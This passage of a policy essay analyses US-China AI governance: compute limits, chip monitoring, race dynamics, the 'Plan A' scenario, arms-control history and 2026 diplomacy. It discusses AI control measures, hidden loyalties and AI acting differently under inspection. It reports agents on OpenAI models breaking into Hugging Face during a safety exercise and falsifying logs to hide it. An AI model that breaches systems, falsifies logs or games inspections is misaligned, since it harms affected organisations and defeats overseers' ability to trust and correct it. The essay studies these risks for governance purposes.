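To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those 16 chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, so 16 running at half that speed would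 take about four years to reach the upper limit. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to the chips.

Counting chips is not enough if developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a training run small enough to need no approval could, in a little over four years, match the largest run the agreement allowed at the start. They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, though they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea.

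They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research. Research is still harder to detect than a data center, because people can do it in their heads.

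Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. But they estimate that a voluntary American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

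The conditions for lifting the ban might include years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that its methods work, and a development project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues would want a halt before states build superintelligence even if researchers solved alignment quickly, because they expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

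### Reasons against racing that alignment would not remove

People who want their country to win the race are unlikely to accept MIRI's view that nobody can control a superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants their assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and care most about survival. On those assumptions, it argues, a race is dangerous at every stage.

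If an American project could one day disarm China, China has a reason to attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each. China might fail to understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres, electricity use and purchases would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

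If the project survived, its builders might lose control of the AI, and an AI able to defeat every foreign army could defeat theirs too. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to take over their own country, so a race that Americans had entered to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. With their illustrative payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the payoffs are invented and make mutual restraint worth five times as much as building alone. A government confident in its engineers might see a much smaller difference between the two.

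Another example in the paper shows how alignment could make restraint harder. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It builds anyway, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that just as bad as losing control. Inspections could change its mind by bringing the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10 per cent. But if alignment research had first cut the chance of losing control to 1 per cent, inspections would have to bring the chance of a secret project below 1 per cent.

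That calculation leaves out the risks of war and dictatorship, which are also reasons not to build. How strong those reasons would still be after alignment succeeded depends on the kind of alignment, as the table shows.

| Danger of racing | If the AI obeys its owner | If the AI is impartial and rivals can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of the AI | Much smaller | Much smaller |
| A rival attacks to stop the project | Remains, and may grow | Smaller, if the rival is convinced in time |
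| A few people seize power at home | Remains, and may grow | Smaller, if the AI refuses to help them |

A general who doubted that a rival state could make its AI obedient might wait for the project to fail, but one who expected it to succeed would fear the AI and have more reason to strike. Impartial alignment would remove that reason only if the general believed, before the AI was finished, that it would be impartial.

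An obedient AI would also help anyone planning a coup. Katzke and Futerman, like Barak, want some principles to override the operators' instructions, but they doubt that a project working fast and in secret would produce a superintelligence compatible with democracy.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a race would lead to a preventive attack. (Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent.) Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they point out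 that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

They also describe ways a war could start without a deliberate decision to stop the project. A state falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its missiles. Because nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes, both sides might also enter a crisis expecting to win. Better alignment would make an automated launch system less likely to malfunction, but it would not make the two sides agree on who was stronger.

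Restraint would be easier if there were no race yet, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in one. They say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that benefit from it. The United States has also loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. Public behavior is weak evidence about secret programs, but a government that assumes its rival is racing may provoke a race.

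Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share what they learn about alignment, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those locks make a warhead safer without making it more destructive, whereas an alignment technique could make a rival's AI both safer and more useful to its army. Sharing such techniques makes most sense when both sides are going to build superintelligence anyway, or when an agreement already limits what they can build.

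### How Plan A reverses the order

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes such an agreement, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race ends badly. It calls the new scenario's strategy Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

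The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when an American president who has lost control of events proposes joint regulation to China. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments order them to supply licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, then move nearly all of them into licensed data centres. Each side's auditors can see what the other is doing there, so neither has to trust the other's promises.

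*What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the plan (Hamamoto, 2026), says that all new training stops in the first year while engineers fit data centres with devices that detect training, but existing models keep running. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that equipment that would let a data centre run models but not train them still needs work.

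Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to check compliance with AI agreements, but warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A avoids some of these obstacles by monitoring the places where developers train AI, and it would not need to monitor people's homes. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Alexander's blog, reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. The post also cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

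Under Plan A, developers have to publish almost all their research when training resumes, although customers' conversations stay private. Companies in other countries can then catch up, and everyone can see what values each developer is training into its AI. That would make it harder to give an AI a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had more success finding such loyalties by checking training data than by questioning finished models, and rivals would have that data.

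In the early 2030s the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together. They pause in the middle of the decade, when AIs match the best human experts. Nobody has to trust these AIs completely, because they work in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Billions of the sealed AIs work for up to ten years on alignment and on other problems such as disease.

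Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them a veto over a few acts that could end the arrangement. The American president and China's leader still make policy, but if either attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear launch for no good reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. The AIs begin to build superintelligence only after they have this veto.

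So Plan A reverses the argument that an aligned AI would stop states from racing. States that distrust each other first reach an agreement, which gives researchers time to align the AI. Trusted AI then allows the pause to end. If researchers never solve alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors.

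The plan allows different alignment targets. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or to let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs to bargain over any conflicts. Like Forethought's loyal delegates, this arrangement could give states a reason to race for a stronger position before the bargaining starts. Plan A limits this incentive by settling shares early. Hamamoto reports that the United States gets 35 per cent of the computing power and robots, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. Each government would know its share in advance, but China would have to accept a smaller one than the United States.

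The veto still depends on assurance, because a government would not let an AI control its missiles unless it was sure that the AI did not secretly serve the other side. The government would also have to want an AI that could refuse its orders, and the Pentagon would not accept even two such limits from Anthropic.

### The authors' odds

Alexander says the team behind the plan expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and reports a calculation that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario itself, according to Hamamoto, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power. The monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox. That is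 little compared with what companies already spend on AI.

The authors are much less confident about politics. In July they put the chance that governments would adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. By October the range was 3 to 15 per cent, according to Hamamoto. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo saw roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

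Eli Lifland, another co-author, gives Plan A a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25 per cent for a race at nearly full speed. The implied 28 per cent chance of takeover under Plan A is well above Kokotajlo's 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. These are all personal judgments, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Taken at face value, they suggest that a plan can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to be adopted. If the only alternative were a race, each percentage point added to the chance of adopting Plan A would add about half a point to the chance of avoiding a takeover.

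### Whether governments would agree to it

The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, objects that this hides the hardest part, which is getting politicians to believe by about 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that they can't deal with it separately from relations with China. The reader thinks most politicians see the two issues as unrelated. The reader also doubts that a government that did believe in superintelligence would leave the technology with private companies, when it could nationalise them or use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon has already threatened to use that law against Anthropic.

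Inspection would be another obstacle. In one of the authors' alternative scenarios, as Hamamoto describes it, an attempted deal fails because the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, whereas in Plan A it lets them in. A sufficiently frightened government might behave differently, but then the plan depends on a frightening event that happens early enough and does little harm.

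China has the more obvious reason to agree, because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The United States would be giving up a lead, and its main reason to do so would be fear of losing control of its own AI. If American engineers announced in 2029 that they had solved operator alignment, the president would have much less reason to offer China a tie. Early progress in alignment could therefore prevent Plan A, unless the president also feared a war or a coup.

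Other countries might object to their share of the benefits. According to Hamamoto, every American adult in the scenario's 2032 receives $45,000 a year from fees on computing power and robots, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. The authors call this a concession to political reality and do not consider it fair.

Governments might also adopt only the parts of Plan A they like. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* predicts that most people will know the plan only as a few short ideas, such as slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. A government could do all three and still keep its research secret, but that secrecy would remove much of the protection against hidden loyalties.

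In August 2026, after publishing the plan, the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States could begin with an easier step by regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match the rules. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's argument that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress. The president also wouldn't have to negotiate with China before acting. But if Chinese developers depend less on American progress than Kokotajlo thinks, the United States would lose some of its lead and get nothing in return.

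### Why restraint may need an end point

Even if governments signed an agreement, they would have to keep it for a long time, which is the strongest argument for putting alignment first. Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and points out that arms-control treaties have lapsed or broken down. Each new government can decide that the agreement no longer serves its interests.

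Technical progress also weakens an agreement over time. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling to a third every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two chips in ten years. A ban on research would slow this trend but might not stop it. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with no large data centres to monitor.

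Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting an agreement that a secret project could be violating and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. A secret project gains most when everyone else has stopped developing AI. Under Plan A, it would also have to outpace the licensed projects, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

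This is partly why Plan A does not recommend an indefinite halt, although it presents the idea sympathetically and says it might be better. Hamamoto reports the plan's reasoning that a halt could collapse within about a decade into another race, and that researchers would have learned less about alignment by then without more capable AIs to study or work with. Scher and colleagues reply that AIs able to solve alignment may be too dangerous to build, and that weaker ones may not be able to solve it. Which side is right depends on how long an agreement could last and how hard alignment is, and nobody has good evidence on either.

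A broken agreement could be worse than none if computing power had kept growing while it held. Kokotajlo estimates that a restarted race might have 10 or even 100 times as much. To address this, Plan A proposes putting each side's new data centres within the other's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each government would destroy its own chips there rather than let its rival capture them. The published research would remain, however, so the new race would still start from a more advanced point.

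When a pause ends, states must therefore have an alternative they prefer to racing. Inspectors who can count chips may be enough to start a pause, but ending it safely requires an AI that rivals can trust, and operator alignment alone would not produce one.

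## What states have agreed to without trusting each other

Rivals have signed weapons agreements for decades without a judge, human or artificial, whom they both trusted. They did so mostly when each side could check the other's compliance itself or could survive being cheated.

### Four attempts to control weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for shared control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic facility and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

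Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and abandon its secret bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Soviet leaders also expected the new authority to side with Washington, because most members of the United Nations did. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without assurance that other countries would not build their own. Baruch's plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

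A shared, impartial AI could run into the same difficulty. The leading state would want to see it working before giving up its own AI, while the state behind would want the leader to give up its AI first. Calling the project international also would not settle whom it served.

The test ban of 1963 required much less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Each could largely monitor compliance from outside the other's territory, since such explosions scatter radioactive dust across borders. An American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test by collecting that dust over the Pacific. Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without inspections. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three, so the treaty left underground tests out.

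After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, nuclear testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests than it had before. An AI race could also continue in ways that an agreement doesn't restrict. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and often to estimate how much electricity it uses, but not to detect what goals its owners are training into a model. An agreement that limited only what governments can observe from outside would not cover alignment.

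The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside what looked like a civilian drug industry. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

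The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, but this did not convince the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to America, wrote that he had long believed the Americans were lying. As in biology, the same people and equipment can do both permitted and forbidden AI research, and the building looks much the same from outside either way.

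The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, used inspectors. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections under New START.

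Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Both countries still had enough warheads to deter an attack when it expired, whereas a state that relied on a rival's AI might be left helpless.

### How AI differs from a warhead

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, can do harm that nobody ordered, whereas a warhead does nothing until somebody launches it. A government with powerful AI has to wonder whether its own systems are pursuing aims of their own, which gives it a selfish reason for caution even if it has no rival. It also has a reason to want a rival's AI under control, because a runaway system could cross the border.

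But this also makes accusations harder to judge. If a Chinese agent shut down an American hospital, American officials might not know whether Beijing had ordered the attack or lost control of the agent. Beijing would deny ordering it in either case. A warning from Beijing before the hospital noticed anything would be better evidence than a denial, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. That is a good argument for having a fast way to send such warnings.

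AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. An AI could notice an inspection and behave better until it ends, and it could be copied overnight. Neither is true of warheads, so the Americans and Russians learned most of what they needed to know by counting them. Counting chips can show how large an AI project might be, but not whom the AI serves.

The financial incentives also differ. An agreement to have fewer warheads can save both governments money, because warheads earn nothing. Limits on AI would reduce companies' revenue and might slow a country's economic growth. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it was going to "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

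### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, since there was no sign that either wanted to hand that decision to a machine. They set up no way to check compliance, which would probably have required showing each other their launch systems.

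Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could also give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hoped to learn similar things about the United States.

*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the first conversation took place in September, when the two countries' trade negotiators met in the United States. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Xi visited Washington later that month. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began.

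The next day China's foreign ministry published eight points of consensus. According to Mint, they included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments' accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept using its own. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what both have agreed to.

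Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up an incident channel, each government would first need a rule requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that rule, a government could not warn its rival about an accident that a company had kept quiet. Triolo said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

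By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged. A full report on how an agent escaped could show a rival how to attack the company that built it.

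Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. Sharing test methods resembles the American decision to tell the Soviets about locks for nuclear weapons. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

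Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If both leaders meant it, this goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But neither government put this agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account of the talks, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

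The promise also leaves a lot undefined. It could let a commander approve a whole operation and leave every choice of target to AI, or it could require a commander to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 30 September, between the two summits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

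The Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but by Bessent's account, Trump told China's leader in November that he accepted a somewhat similar limit. One possible reason is that this limit also applies to China. Another is that it hardly constrains the United States, because nobody can enforce what two presidents agree to in conversation, while Anthropic could have built its contractual ban into Claude.

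The next round of the AI dialogue, again part of the trade talks, was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments discuss the more demanding subject of what developers must do before they release a system.

Trump and Xi discussed only keeping AI under human control, which is operator alignment. Neither has proposed that his country's AI should give weight to the other country's values. An agent that obeys its commanders perfectly, even when a general tells it to attack the other side, would satisfy both the Chinese and the American accounts of what they agreed in Shenzhen.

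### Why neither government has accepted a slowdown

The American reason is fear of China. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk the United States faced from AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". In race-modelling terms, these statements express very high enmity.

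Bessent also argues that racing is the safe choice. He told CNBC that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Better AI may well help with defence, but he was wrong about where the attacks come from. The best-known attack by AI agents in 2026 involved models made by OpenAI, an American company.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but he also called for watching AI carefully. He told reporters that he and Xi wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

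Chinese officials talk less about winning, at least in public. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear should not lead to limits that hold AI back. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. This is an adviser's opinion rather than a government decision, but it fits with what Xi said in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for AI that "always remains under human control", and like Gao, he did not ask for a pause.

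China's other complaint is about American export controls. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting sales of advanced technology to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules limiting remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the United States wants only China to slow down.

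Washington can reply that the chips are used to train military AI as well as chatbots. Both governments have a point, but the controls make it harder to present a deal as fair. They resemble Baruch's timetable, under which the weaker side would have had to accept limits while the stronger side kept its lead.

China may also believe it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can close the gap. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946, three years before it tested its own atomic bomb. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

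### Whether failures bring rivals to talks

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo thinks unauthorised access like this is a likely reason for a government to use the new channel.

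The incidents strengthened calls for slower development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea of slowing down. People who profit from a race are harder to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to technology when they ask to slow it. But they also compete with one another, so each has reason to want a limit that binds the rest.

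In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of a superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. By then a slowdown had supporters in the companies and in Congress, but Trump still rejected it. He dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead.

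His administration did ask companies for more safeguards. At a White House meeting on 3 December, six large technology companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards for controlling their AI by the end of January 2027. They also promised a plan for technical controls to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That wording closely matches what had happened at Hugging Face, so the incidents probably influenced this promise. The companies did not agree to build AI more slowly.

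The incidents are a weaker explanation for the talks with China. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold them, two months before the break-in. Chow's report on the renewed dialogue appeared on 11 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Earlier worries about AI may have mattered, but these incidents could not have caused the agreement.

The incidents could have affected what the two governments discussed. The incident channel came in September, after the break-in, and is suited to that kind of accident. But trade is another plausible cause. Bessent and He are their countries' leading trade negotiators, they held the first AI dialogue during trade talks, and both governments wanted to extend a tariff truce. An AI hotline is also an easy way to make a summit look productive. Without records of the negotiators' discussions, it is impossible to tell how much the incidents contributed.

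Before the break-in, Bessent said the biggest risk was China getting ahead. In November, months after the break-in, he said "We must stay ahead". The incidents did not make him more willing to slow down, though they may have made him more willing to have a hotline. This comparison is rough, because he is only one official and was speaking in public, where admitting fear would have weakened his bargaining position.

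The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both American and Soviet leaders. Their governments agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a nuclear test ban treaty in August. But they had begun negotiating a test ban in 1958, so the crisis seems to have sped up an agreement they were already working on.

There is better evidence that the Chernobyl disaster led to an agreement. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on warning other countries about radiation leaks. A Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. By September, governments including the Soviet Union's had adopted a binding convention on early notification. It is hard to explain that speed without the explosion. But the convention only required countries to report accidents. They could keep their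 reactors running, and most countries with nuclear power continued to use it.

So far AI has followed the same pattern, with failures leading at most to better warnings and closer supervision. A worse accident might have a larger effect. In the earlier worked example, two states could hold back together if either faced a 50 per cent risk of disaster from building alone. Trump plainly does not believe the risk is near that high, and agents that break into a website may look to him like a security problem that engineers can fix. An accident could also deepen suspicion if one government blamed the other, a danger that an incident channel is supposed to reduce.

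It is harder to judge whether a success would do more to bring rivals together. No government has offered its rival an AI that serves both countries and that the rival could check, so nobody has seen how a state would respond.
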